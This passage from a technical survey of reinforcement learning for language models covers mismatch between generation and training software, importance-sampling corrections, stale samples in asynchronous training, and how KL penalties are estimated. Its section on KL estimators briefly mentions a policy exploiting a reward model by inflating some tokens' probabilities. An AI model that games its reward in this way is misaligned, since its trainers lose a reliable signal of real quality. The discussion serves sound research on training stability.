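An $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 gives a ratio $k$ of 1.58 when $p = 0.1$, but only 1.006 when $p = 0.99$. In their data the typical size of $\varepsilon$ hardly depended on $p$, so large ratios occur mostly at tokens the policy was unsure about.

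### From one token to a whole response

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, a paper from Alibaba's Qwen team, separate the two problems by splitting each token's ratio in two. Write $\mu$ for probabilities from the generation software and $\pi$ for those from the training software:

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}}_{\text{staleness}}$$

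The reward is for the whole response, so an exact correction would multiply it by the whole response's ratio, which is the product of the token ratios. Small errors in the token ratios can make this product very inaccurate, especially if they are all in the same direction. If every token's ratio is 1% too high, the product over 1,000 tokens is too large by a factor of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If the 1% errors are randomly high or low, they mostly cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4.

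Zheng and colleagues ask when an algorithm can avoid this product and work with one token at a time. Write each token's ratio as $1 + \delta_t$. Then

$$\prod_t (1+\delta_t) = 1 + \sum_t \delta_t + \sum_{i<j} \delta_i \delta_j + \dots \;\approx\; 1 + \sum_t \delta_t$$

If the later terms are small enough to drop, the gradient of the expected reward becomes

$$\nabla J \approx \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)}\Big]$$

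This is the ordinary policy gradient with each token weighted by its own ratio. The approximation is accurate only when the errors are small in total over the whole response, not just at each token. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the approximation gives 1.10 for ten tokens, where the exact product is 1.105. For 100 tokens it gives 2 instead of 2.7, and for 1,000 tokens it gives 11 instead of 21,000.

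The argument implies that leaving the mismatch ratio out of the objective makes the gradient wrong even to first order. To test this, Zheng and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on 4,096 maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1. They deliberately made the mismatch large by generating text with 8-bit numbers and training with 16-bit ones. With one update per batch, the policy gradient with the per-token correction was the most stable method and scored highest. Without the correction, training quickly collapsed. Dividing by response length, as GRPO does, kept training stable but lowered the scores.

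These results are consistent with the argument, but it does not establish how large the errors can get before training fails. The runs also capped the correction at 5, so even the successful ones did not use the exact first-order objective.

### Collapse from mismatch alone

When an ordinary run collapses, the cause could be the mismatch, stale text, a bad learning rate or a bad reward. To isolate the mismatch, *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* introduces VeXact, a generation program that uses the same kernels as the training software and always adds numbers in the same order. Its probabilities match the training software's to the last bit.

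The first comparison used plain REINFORCE, with rewards based on checking maths answers. It made one update per batch, so the samples were never stale. When vLLM generated the samples, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, the same model kept improving, reaching a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. A dense 1.7-billion-parameter model was also much more stable with VeXact. Only the generation program differed, so in these runs the mismatch was enough to cause a collapse.

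The second comparison used GRPO with the dense model and several updates per batch. GRPO needs the old policy's probabilities, which the program can either recompute in the training software or store during generation. With recomputed probabilities, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered, and later dropped almost to zero. With stored probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed around 0.93, and runs with other random seeds gave similar results.

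Storing the probabilities failed even though it puts the right number in the denominator. According to the paper, this is because the gradient still comes from the training software, and a change that raises a token's probability there may not raise it in the generation software. In the first ten steps of a test on school maths problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

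### Is it a numerical problem or an optimisation problem?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision* that the mismatch is mainly an optimisation problem. They trained a dense 4-billion-parameter model on about 13,000 maths problems, again with one update per batch. Validation accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. The gradient norm had also been growing. They attribute this growth to noise, because the true gradient should shrink as a model fits its training data. When they cut the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$, the mismatch stayed low. They hypothesise that noisy updates push the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects.

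Their argument for smaller steps comes from a standard bound. For a learning rate $\eta$, the expected progress is proportional to $\eta$, while the loss from noise is proportional to $\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate halves the expected progress but cuts the loss from noise to a quarter.

Zhang and colleagues use a jump in response length as a warning sign to time their learning rate cuts, because a low rate from the start would waste the early part of the run, when training is still stable. In their runs, the average response length jumped from about 1,000 tokens to 3,000 or more around step 100, well before the collapse. They also prove that the mismatch's effect on the gradient is at most proportional to the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate at a fixed interval, equal to 1.8 times the step number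 of the jump, down to a tenth of its starting value.

This stabilised both models tested, but there is little evidence for the factor of 1.8. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came at step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps both worked, while 250 only delayed the collapse. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the jump came at step 90. An interval of 160 steps worked best, and 204 led to a decline. Both models belong to the same family and were trained on the same data.

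A feedback loop would fit both papers' results. The mismatch distorts the updates, and the distorted updates move the weights to places where the mismatch is larger. Either removing the mismatch or shrinking the updates would then break the loop. Each paper's results rule out the simplest version of the other's explanation. If noisy optimisation were the whole cause, the VeXact runs should have collapsed too, since they differed only in the generation program. If the mismatch were just a fixed rounding error, a lower learning rate should not have reduced it.

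Yu and colleagues measured where the mismatch is largest before training, but the size of the initial mismatch does not predict which runs will fail. Small dense models, which start with little mismatch, collapsed in both of the other papers. Yu and colleagues' mixture-of-experts models, trained on school maths problems without correction, all finished slightly better than they started.

### Correcting the ratio

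Teams that keep a mismatched generator can multiply each token's gradient by the mismatch ratio $k$, a technique called importance sampling. Using the exact ratio corrects the mismatch on average for each token, given the text before it, but a few huge values can dominate an update. In a mixture-of-experts model that Yu and colleagues had already trained with reinforcement learning, tokens with $k$ above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the ratio's variance. Most methods therefore limit the ratio and accept some bias.

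Truncated importance sampling (TIS) replaces any ratio above a cap $C$ with $C$. IcePop masks a token (drops it from the update) if its ratio falls outside a fixed interval. KPop, a later variant, masks a token when the KL divergence between the two programs' probabilities for it is too large. Other methods apply a cap or a mask to the product of the ratios over the whole response.

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from the Qwen team, also works with whole responses, but it uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product. In the earlier example, the geometric mean is 1.01, while the product is 21,000. The smaller number is easier to work with, but it is no longer the exact correction for the response.

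Yu and colleagues' own method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), uses a cap that depends on the token's probability:

$$\min\big(k,\; 1 + \lambda(1-p)\big)$$

With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the cap is 3.07 for a token with probability 0.1 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. The same difference in log-odds therefore triggers the cap at every probability except those very close to 1, where they loosen it to avoid cutting differences caused only by rounding. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school maths problems with each method. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five maths benchmarks and three random seeds.

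| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 35.2 | 67.8 |
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
| TIS | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| KPop | 33.5 | 36.2 | 69.1 |
| Cap on whole response | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Mask on whole response | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| GSPO | 28.9 | 36.5 | 69.2 |
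| 16-bit FP16 numbers | 31.0 | 36.1 | 68.5 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

CIS scores highest each time, but by less than one point, and scores often varied by half a point or more between seeds. The order of the other methods changes from model to model. For example, GSPO is no better than the untrained model in the first column but second best in the third.

Badly chosen limits hurt accuracy far more than having no limits. When Yu and colleagues lowered the TIS cap on the first model from 2 to 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as CIS does, accuracy fell to 8.9%. When they kept the CIS cap but also raised small ratios, it fell to 6.0%.

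Papers also disagree about whether TIS prevents collapse. Of the corrections Zhang and colleagues tried, only TIS applied to single tokens prevented it. Qi and colleagues found that truncated versions collapsed sooner than untruncated ones. The results may differ because the two groups truncated different ratios. Zhang and colleagues made one update per batch, so their ratio reflected only the mismatch between the two programs. The ratio that Qi and colleagues truncated also included changes in the policy since sampling, and truncating it weakens updates that would make rare tokens more common. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

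The VeXact experiments support combining TIS on single tokens with rejection of whole responses whose accumulated mismatch is too large. This combination came close to matching the run with no mismatch, while rejection without TIS did less well. Rejection also wastes the compute used to generate the discarded responses, and its thresholds are hard to set without a mismatch-free run like VeXact's for comparison.

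### Replaying experts and using finer numbers

Other remedies make the mismatch itself smaller. Routing replay records which experts handled each token and makes the training software use the same ones during the update. One version replays the choices the training software made with the old weights, which helps only with staleness. The other replays the generation software's choices, which also reduces the mismatch. Both bias the update, because the policy being trained uses the recorded experts instead of the ones its own router would pick.

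Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that the benefit of replaying expert choices depends on how stale the text is. With one update per batch, replaying the generator's choices reduced the mismatch but did not improve the scores. With two or four updates, training collapsed early if either replay or clipping was removed. Replaying the training software's choices worked better at two updates, but at four and eight it could not keep training stable, and replaying the generator's choices worked better.

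A simpler idea is to use a number format that rounds more finely. The two common 16-bit formats, BF16 and FP16, divide their bits differently, so FP16 rounds about eight times more finely but covers a much smaller range of sizes. In 2025 Penghui Qi and colleagues proposed using FP16 for both sampling and training to reduce the mismatch, but later results are less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues saw the same collapse with FP16 as with BF16, and their learning-rate schedule prevented it in both. In Yu and colleagues' table, using FP16 scores within 0.3 points of using no correction on all three models. Finer rounding makes near-ties between experts less likely to flip, but it does not make the two programs add numbers in the same order.

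### Limits on measured divergence

As described earlier, PPO's clip restricts rare tokens too much and common ones too little, so Qi and colleagues limit the amount of probability moved instead. The mismatch strengthens their case because it makes the ratios of rare tokens especially noisy. Their method, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), drops a token from the update if the policy has already moved in the direction of the advantage and

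$$|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \mu_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)| > \delta$$

*Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) similarly argues for limiting the absolute change, noting that rare tokens are often exploratory.

Qi and colleagues tested the method on 1,460 maths problems that their 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close. Methods without a limit collapsed, even at a learning rate around $10^{-6}$. DPPO also collapsed when they measured the change from probabilities recomputed in the training software instead of those stored during sampling. This result conflicts with the common practice of using recomputed probabilities. Zheng and colleagues clipped relative to recomputed probabilities, and their runs with several updates per batch were stable only with routing replay. Using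 the stored probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes up about a quarter of training.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent collapse. It was enough to block updates that lowered the probability of a token in a below-average response by more than 0.5 in total, which were at most 0.5% of all updates. A limit of 0.8 was too loose. In this test, most of the damage came from a small number of updates that lowered the probability of tokens the model had been likely to produce.

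On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without routing replay also beat the older methods that used it, and adding replay improved DPPO further. DPPO performed about the same whether it used only the sampled token or also the 20 most likely tokens. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) compares a wider family of such limits and finds that results depend heavily on which divergence the limit uses and how the program estimates it.

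### Stale text

Even if the generator computes exactly the same probabilities as the trainer when given the same weights, its responses can be stale, meaning they were sampled with older weights than the trainer now has. Lambert explains that teams accept this to avoid delays. In synchronous training, the whole batch waits for its slowest response, and reasoning models sometimes write very long ones. Asynchronous systems keep the generator running and copy new weights to it from time to time.

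Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied the number of updates between copies, $S$, and the learning rate, $\eta$. They trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on maths problems with verifiable rewards and no correction for staleness. The table shows the update at which the reward collapsed, which was the same for both models.

| Updates between copies | $\eta = 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ | $10^{-7}$ |
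|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Whether a run collapses depends on the product $S\eta$. All runs with a product of $1.6 \times 10^{-6}$ or less were stable, and all runs at $3.2 \times 10^{-6}$ or more collapsed. A team that doubles the interval between copies should therefore halve the learning rate. Among the runs that failed, the time of collapse depended only on the learning rate. The exact agreement within each column is partly due to coarse measurement, since collapse can show up only when the generator receives new weights. With $S = 32$ and the highest learning rate, collapse showed up at the first copy.

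A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it. With 32 updates between copies, a run at $10^{-7}$ looked healthy for most of its 320 updates before failing, while runs at $8 \times 10^{-8}$ and below lasted about 1,400 updates. The low learning rate in *Beyond Precision* may also have only delayed the collapse. If the relationship held there, cutting the rate tenfold would move the collapse from step 300 to about step 3,000, and only a longer run could show that the lower rate had prevented it. Those runs had no staleness, though, so the relationship may not hold.

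Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, adjust the learning rate automatically, lowering it when the effective sample size falls. For responses with importance weights $w_i$, this size is usually $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$. If 99 responses have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the batch is equivalent to only about four equally weighted responses. With this method, training stayed stable with text up to 128 steps old.

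*Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) avoids the problem by overlapping sampling and training in a way that still trains only on text from the current policy. *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026) instead reports that a simple algorithm designed for old text matched or beat GRPO on competition maths and code with fewer samples. The collapses with GRPO therefore show only that GRPO handles old text badly without help.

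### Staleness with a learned reward model

Most of the evidence so far comes from maths with verifiable rewards, but Noukhovitch and colleagues studied staleness in RLHF with a learned reward model. They trained a 410-million-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and judged the summaries with a larger "gold" reward model. The policy generated enough text for $N$ updates at a time, so with $N = 64$ the last update used text from 63 updates earlier.

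PPO's win rate fell as $N$ rose, though $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. All the runs followed the same curve of win rate against KL divergence from the reference model, so staleness slowed PPO's progress but did not make it drift further from the reference model to reach the same win rate.

Of the algorithms tested, online DPO was the most robust to old text. It samples two responses, ranks them with the reward model and trains on the pair with Rafailov and colleagues' loss. At $N = 64$, it was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount. Using a larger policy made training more robust to old text, but using a larger reward model did not. When the team instead made several updates on the same text, the smaller models learned more from each sample but drifted further from the reference model for the same win rate.

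Noukhovitch and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with online DPO, once synchronously and once asynchronously on text one update old. Both versions won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written responses, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. Both runs used vLLM for sampling and other software for training, so this comparison tests the effect of stale text but not of the mismatch between programs. The summarisation experiments tested the two effects together, because the synchronous runs used one library throughout while the asynchronous runs sampled with vLLM. The final win rates and KL divergences still matched.

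Short responses may be one reason the summarisation runs were much less sensitive to mismatches between the two programs than the maths runs. A 1% error per token, always in the same direction, compounds to a factor of only 1.7 over a 53-token summary. The summarisation runs also lasted only 256 updates and had a KL penalty that discouraged the policy from moving far.

More recent work with preference rewards is also encouraging, though it offers less evidence about how training fails. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* reports speedups of four times or more over strong baselines, including online DPO, on tasks that include preference tuning. Qi and colleagues trained two chat models of 4 and 9 billion parameters against a learned reward model, and DPPO raised the reward faster and further than GRPO for both. One of their DPPO models also reached a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on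 AlpacaEval 2.0, which is better evidence of quality than the reward model's own score.

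## The KL penalty that holds the policy near its starting point

The KL penalty discourages the policy from drifting far from its starting point over a whole run, while the limits covered so far are meant to restrict how far each batch moves it. Training programs can only estimate this drift from samples, and some implementations only add noise or even push the policy further from its starting point. Several recipes from 2026 leave the penalty out, but the evidence for doing so comes mostly from training with verifiable rewards.

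### What β does

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses. The reference model writes the first with probability 0.99 and the second with probability 0.01, and their rewards are 0 and 1. By the closed-form solution in the first section, the ideal policy writes the second response with probability

$$\pi^*(\text{second}) = \frac{0.01\,e^{1/\beta}}{0.99 + 0.01\,e^{1/\beta}}$$

| β | Ideal probability of the second response | KL from reference (nats) |
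|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 22% | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 2.1 |
| 0.15 | 89% | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 4.6 |

A policy that always wrote the second response would be $\log(1/0.01) = 4.6$ nats from the reference model. At $\beta = 1$, it would gain one point of reward but incur a penalty of 4.6 points, so the ideal policy stays close to the reference model. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is only 0.46 points, and the ideal policy writes the second response almost every time.

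The same calculation applies to a whole class of responses, such as all summaries that use a certain trick. If the class scores $\Delta$ points more than everything else, it makes up over half of the ideal policy's output once its reference probability exceeds about $e^{-\Delta/\beta}$. For a lead of one point and $\beta = 0.05$, a common setting, that threshold is about two in a billion, so the penalty allows a very large change from the reference policy. The policy may never change that much in practice, because it has to sample such a response before training can reinforce it.

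### Three estimates of one quantity

The exact KL divergence is an average over all possible responses. The program has only the sampled tokens and the two models' probabilities for them. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, list three estimates that John Schulman proposed in 2020 and that most training code still uses. Write $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$ for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's. Then

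$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac12 (\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The table applies them to an invented position where the vocabulary has only three tokens.

| Token | Policy | Reference | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 0.193 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.693 | 0.240 | 0.307 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.55 | −0.318 | 0.051 | 0.057 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | | 0.150 | 0.164 | 0.150 |

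The true KL divergence at this position is 0.150 nats, so $k_1$ and $k_3$ are right on average and $k_2$ is a little too high. The average of $u$ over the policy's samples is always 1, so adding $u - 1$ to $k_1$ leaves the mean unchanged. The added term also cancels most of the noise. Here it reduces the standard deviation from 0.55 for $k_1$ to 0.08 for $k_3$.

This advantage can disappear once the two models are far apart. If training has cut a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.001, $u$ is 100. When the policy samples that token, $k_1$ is −4.6 and $k_3$ is about 94.

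### A correct value can have the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the KL divergence, and an estimate with the right average does not automatically supply it. The policy's weights affect the average in two ways. They change the estimate for any given response, and they change how often the policy writes that response. For an estimate $\hat k$ of a whole response's divergence, this gives two terms:

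$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat k] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\nabla \hat k] + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat k\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

A program that adds the penalty to the loss computes only the first term of the gradient, because it treats the sampled text as fixed data. Subtracting the penalty from the reward instead gives only the second term, because the program then treats the penalty as a constant. Whether one term is enough depends on how the KL divergence is estimated.

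With $k_1$ in the reward, the second term is the whole gradient, because the first term, $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi]$, is zero. It is zero because the probabilities always sum to 1, which is also why PPO can subtract a baseline.

With $k_1$ in the loss, the program keeps only the gradient term that averages to zero. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out of the gradient and the penalty doesn't pull the policy towards it. For freshly sampled text, this is equivalent to subtracting $\beta$ from every token's advantage. With rewards of 0 or 1, RLOO's advantages lie between −1 and 1. Setting $\beta = 1$ then makes every advantage zero or negative, so no update directly raises the probability of a good response.

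With $k_3$ in the loss, which is GRPO's usual version, the gradient for each token is $(1-u)\nabla \log \pi$. On average this is the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ at each position. This is often called the forward KL, and it averages over the reference model's tokens instead of the policy's. It still pulls the policy back, but with a different strength. For token A the weight is 0.5, compared with a log-ratio of 0.69. If training had raised a token's probability from 0.0005 to 0.5, the log-ratio would be 6.9 but the weight would still be just under 1. A policy exploits a reward model by making some tokens much more likely, and with this version the weight on those tokens never exceeds 1.

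With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty can push the policy away from the reference model, because $k_3$ is positive whether a token has become more or less likely. The policy already uses token B half as often as the reference model does, but the token's penalty is 0.307, twice the average, so training lowers its probability further. The penalty grows as the token becomes rarer. With $k_1$ in the reward, the same token receives a bonus of 0.693, which brings its probability back up.

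The gradient of $k_2$ in the loss is the log-ratio times $\nabla \log \pi$, which is correct on average at a single position. So $k_2$ gives a better gradient there than $k_3$ does, even though $k_2$ is the only estimate whose value is biased.

No penalty in the loss accounts for the effect of a token on the text after it. Suppose the policy opens a reply with "Absolutely", which the reference model finds almost as likely, and then continues in a gushing style that adds 5 nats. Yao and colleagues show that the correct penalty for the token at position $t$ uses the log-ratios from there to the end:

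$$\beta \sum_{j \ge t} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j \mid s_j)}$$

With this sum, the opening word gets the blame for the 5 nats. With a penalty in the loss, it gets almost none.

### What happened when researchers trained with each version

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) first checked the algebra on tiny models of binary sequences, for which they could compute the exact gradient. Only $k_1$ in the reward gave an unbiased gradient, and $k_3$ in the reward gave the most biased one. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition maths problems with verifiable rewards, using RLOO with five responses per prompt and $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

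| Estimate | Where the program adds it | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| $k_1$ | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| $k_3$ | Reward | Wrong, can push away from the reference | Collapse |
| $k_3$ | Loss | That of the forward KL | Stable |

With $k_1$ in the loss, Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was more stable, and its stable runs performed about as well as runs with no penalty, as expected from the zero gradient. With $k_3$ in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every $\beta$.

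Of the two stable versions, $k_1$ in the reward led to higher scores than $k_3$ in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher (in relative terms) on maths and 19% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology, which it had not trained on. Llama's scores were 16% higher on maths and 4% higher on the sciences.

Another experiment provides strong evidence that the gradient matters more than the choice of estimate. Adding the same penalty to both the reward and the loss restores both terms of the gradient. When Shah and colleagues did this with $k_3$, Qwen trained well and performed better than with $k_3$ in the loss alone, even though $k_3$ in the reward alone had made it collapse.

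The gap between the two stable versions is harder to interpret. Equal values of $\beta$ do not mean an equally strong pull toward the reference model, and smaller values gave higher scores with both versions. The policy stayed closer to the reference model, as measured by the forward KL, when $k_3$ was in the loss, so part of that version's disadvantage could come from a stronger pull instead of a biased gradient. Shah and colleagues examined drift and output variety but could not explain the gap with either.

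### A complication in GRPO

The advice to put $k_1$ in the reward does not carry over to GRPO, because GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose all four responses to a maths problem are correct and lie 4, 5, 6 and 7 nats from the reference model. Without a penalty, all the advantages would be zero. Adding the penalty to the reward makes them 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, whether $\beta$ is 0.1 or 0.001, because the division cancels $\beta$. On such prompts the policy therefore trains only on the penalty, and lowering $\beta$ does not weaken its effect.

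Yao and colleagues describe the problem more generally. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, and the reward is 0 or 1, GRPO on average follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the gradient of $p$. This produces the extra weight, described earlier, on very easy and very hard problems. A penalty inside the reward is amplified in a similar way, so its strength depends on how hard the problem is.

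They propose computing GRPO's advantages from the scores alone and then subtracting the sum of log-ratios given above. In maths training with Qwen3 base models, putting the penalty in the reward before normalising led to collapse, as they had predicted. Their version kept the policy closer to the reference model than penalties in the loss did. In the main test with a large model, the policy trained with their version also solved more problems within 16 attempts. These results do not contradict those of Shah and colleagues, who used RLOO and, in other experiments, Dr. GRPO, because neither method divides by the standard deviation.

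### When the measured KL is negative

A KL divergence can't be negative. Individual tokens often have a negative $k_1$, like tokens B and C above, but the average over many of the policy's own responses should be positive. A small negative value in the first few batches may be noise. When the two models are close, the standard deviation of a response's log-ratio is roughly the square root of twice the KL divergence. At a true divergence of 0.5 nats, that is about 1, and the average over 512 responses is typically off by 0.04. A reading that stays below zero for many batches almost certainly has a cause other than noise.

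Usually the text did not come from the distribution whose probabilities the program is using. If $\mu$ is the distribution that actually produced the text, the average of $k_1$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu \,\|\, \pi)$$

The measured KL is correct when $\mu$ and $\pi$ are the same, because the last term is then zero, but it can be negative when they differ.

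A minimum response length can cause this. Suppose the policy has learned to write short summaries, and after 20 tokens it gives the end marker a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the reference model. If the sampling settings forbid the end marker before token 40, the program has to draw another token. The policy gave all other tokens a total probability of 0.1 and the reference model gave them 0.7, so the log-ratio at this position will be around $\log(0.1/0.7) = -1.9$. Every later position where the settings block the end marker can add a similar amount.

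Padding can also cause it. Programs add padding tokens to short responses so that all responses in a batch have the same length, and they should leave those positions out of the sum. If a bug includes them, the reading contains probabilities from positions where neither model has learned to make sensible predictions. Forty padding positions with an average log-ratio of −0.1 lower the reading by 4 nats.

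The fault also affects training, because a negative $k_1$ in the reward acts as a bonus that grows as the policy makes the sampled text less likely. At $\beta = 0.05$, a response with a $k_1$ of −20 nats adds 1 point to the reward. Since $k_2$ and $k_3$ are never negative, they don't reveal the problem, so it makes sense to log the average of $k_1$ even if the loss uses another estimate.

### Adjusting β during training

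Choosing $\beta$ sets the price of drift but not the amount, so runs with the same $\beta$ can end at different distances from the reference model. To make runs comparable, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target distance for some experiments and adjusted $\beta$ after every batch. If $D$ is the measured KL divergence and $D^*$ is the target, then

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = (1 + 0.1\,e)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{D}{D^*} - 1,\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right)$$

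If the target is 6 nats and the program measures 9, the relative error is 0.5. The formula clips this to 0.2, so $\beta$ rises by 2%, the same increase that a reading of 60 nats would produce.

These small steps make the controller slow to recover from a bad start. Early in training the policy is still close to the reference model, so the KL divergence is far below the target and $\beta$ falls by 2% per batch. After 100 batches it is down to 13% of its starting value. If the KL divergence then rises quickly past the target, $\beta$ takes about 100 more batches to climb back, and the policy may drift far from the reference model in the meantime.

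In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) report a failure that fits this pattern. They trained a 125-million-parameter dialogue model with PPO against a learned reward model, starting from $\beta = 0.05$ and using Ziegler's controller. Partway through the run the reward began to fall. They attribute this to the policy having moved so far from the reference model that the penalty outweighed the score. In an invented example, a divergence of 60 nats with $\beta = 0.1$ gives a penalty of 6 points, while the scores of good and bad replies may differ by only 1 or 2. Training then mostly pulls the policy back and does little to improve the replies.

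Without any penalty, the same model reached a higher reward at a much larger KL divergence. The comparison used one small model and one seed and did not include a fixed $\beta$, so it doesn't show that the adjustment itself was the cause. The team also saw instability in PPO without the controller. Their algorithm, Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment (APA), drops the controller and trains each token's log-probability towards a fixed target, the starting model's log-probability plus the advantage divided by a constant $\lambda$. $\lambda$ plays the role of $\beta$, and raising it kept the policy closer to the starting model but lowered the reward somewhat.

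According to Lambert, practice has since returned to a small fixed $\beta$, or to none in many runs with verifiable rewards. Hugging Face has deleted the adaptive controller from its TRL library, and open-instruct, the Allen Institute for AI's training code, uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05 in the loss. *REBEL* (2024) used the same fixed value for PPO, RLOO and REINFORCE in its summarisation experiments with a learned reward model.

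Lambert doesn't explain the change, but a fixed $\beta$ has clear advantages. The objective stays the same throughout the run, so a change in the net reward reflects a change in the policy and not in the weight of the penalty. Researchers also don't have to choose a target KL divergence. Six nats might be a lot for a 50-token summary and very little for a 5,000-token answer, because the divergence adds up over tokens. Two runs with the same $\beta$ can still end up at different distances from the starting point, but researchers can compare them at equal KL divergence instead of at equal numbers of steps.

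The coefficient $\beta$ can also follow a schedule fixed in advance. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a small Gemma 4 model to write database queries with $\beta = 0.005$ for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40, and zero after that. Without a penalty, entropy (a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are) fell from about 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps. The schedule slowed this fall, and accuracy kept improving well after the step at which it levelled off in the run without a penalty.

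### The case for dropping it

Even when the penalty works as intended, it slows the rise in reward. It also requires a reference model, which adds about 14 gigabytes of weights for a 7-billion-parameter policy and an extra pass over every response.

*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large open-weight model, removes the penalty from its reasoning stage "to accelerate RL improvement". The rewards in that stage are 0 or 1. Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 also uses no penalty and no reference model. GLM-5's recipe does not give up on staying close to earlier models, however. Its last stage samples responses from the policy and replaces the advantage with

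$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

where the teachers are the final models from earlier stages. This is the per-token $k_1$ penalty with a teacher as the reference model and no other reward. So GLM-5 maximises the reward first and pulls the policy back afterwards, in order to recover skills that it lost along the way.

In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) also set $\beta = 0$ when training models of 2 to 27 billion parameters to carry out tasks in a computer terminal. Lambert, a co-author, says a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

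They had to stabilise training by other means, because runs often collapsed after about 300 steps. They used DPPO, which limits drift from the policy that sampled the text, and sampled 32 responses per prompt instead of 8. They also computed the model's output layer in 32-bit precision to reduce the mismatch between generation and training software. Sometimes making the test environments more reliable was enough for a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly up to 1,000. Lambert argues that in such long tasks the main danger is drift from the policy that sampled the text, not from the starting model. If so, a penalty for drifting from the starting model would address that danger only indirectly, which fits the trade-off the team measured.

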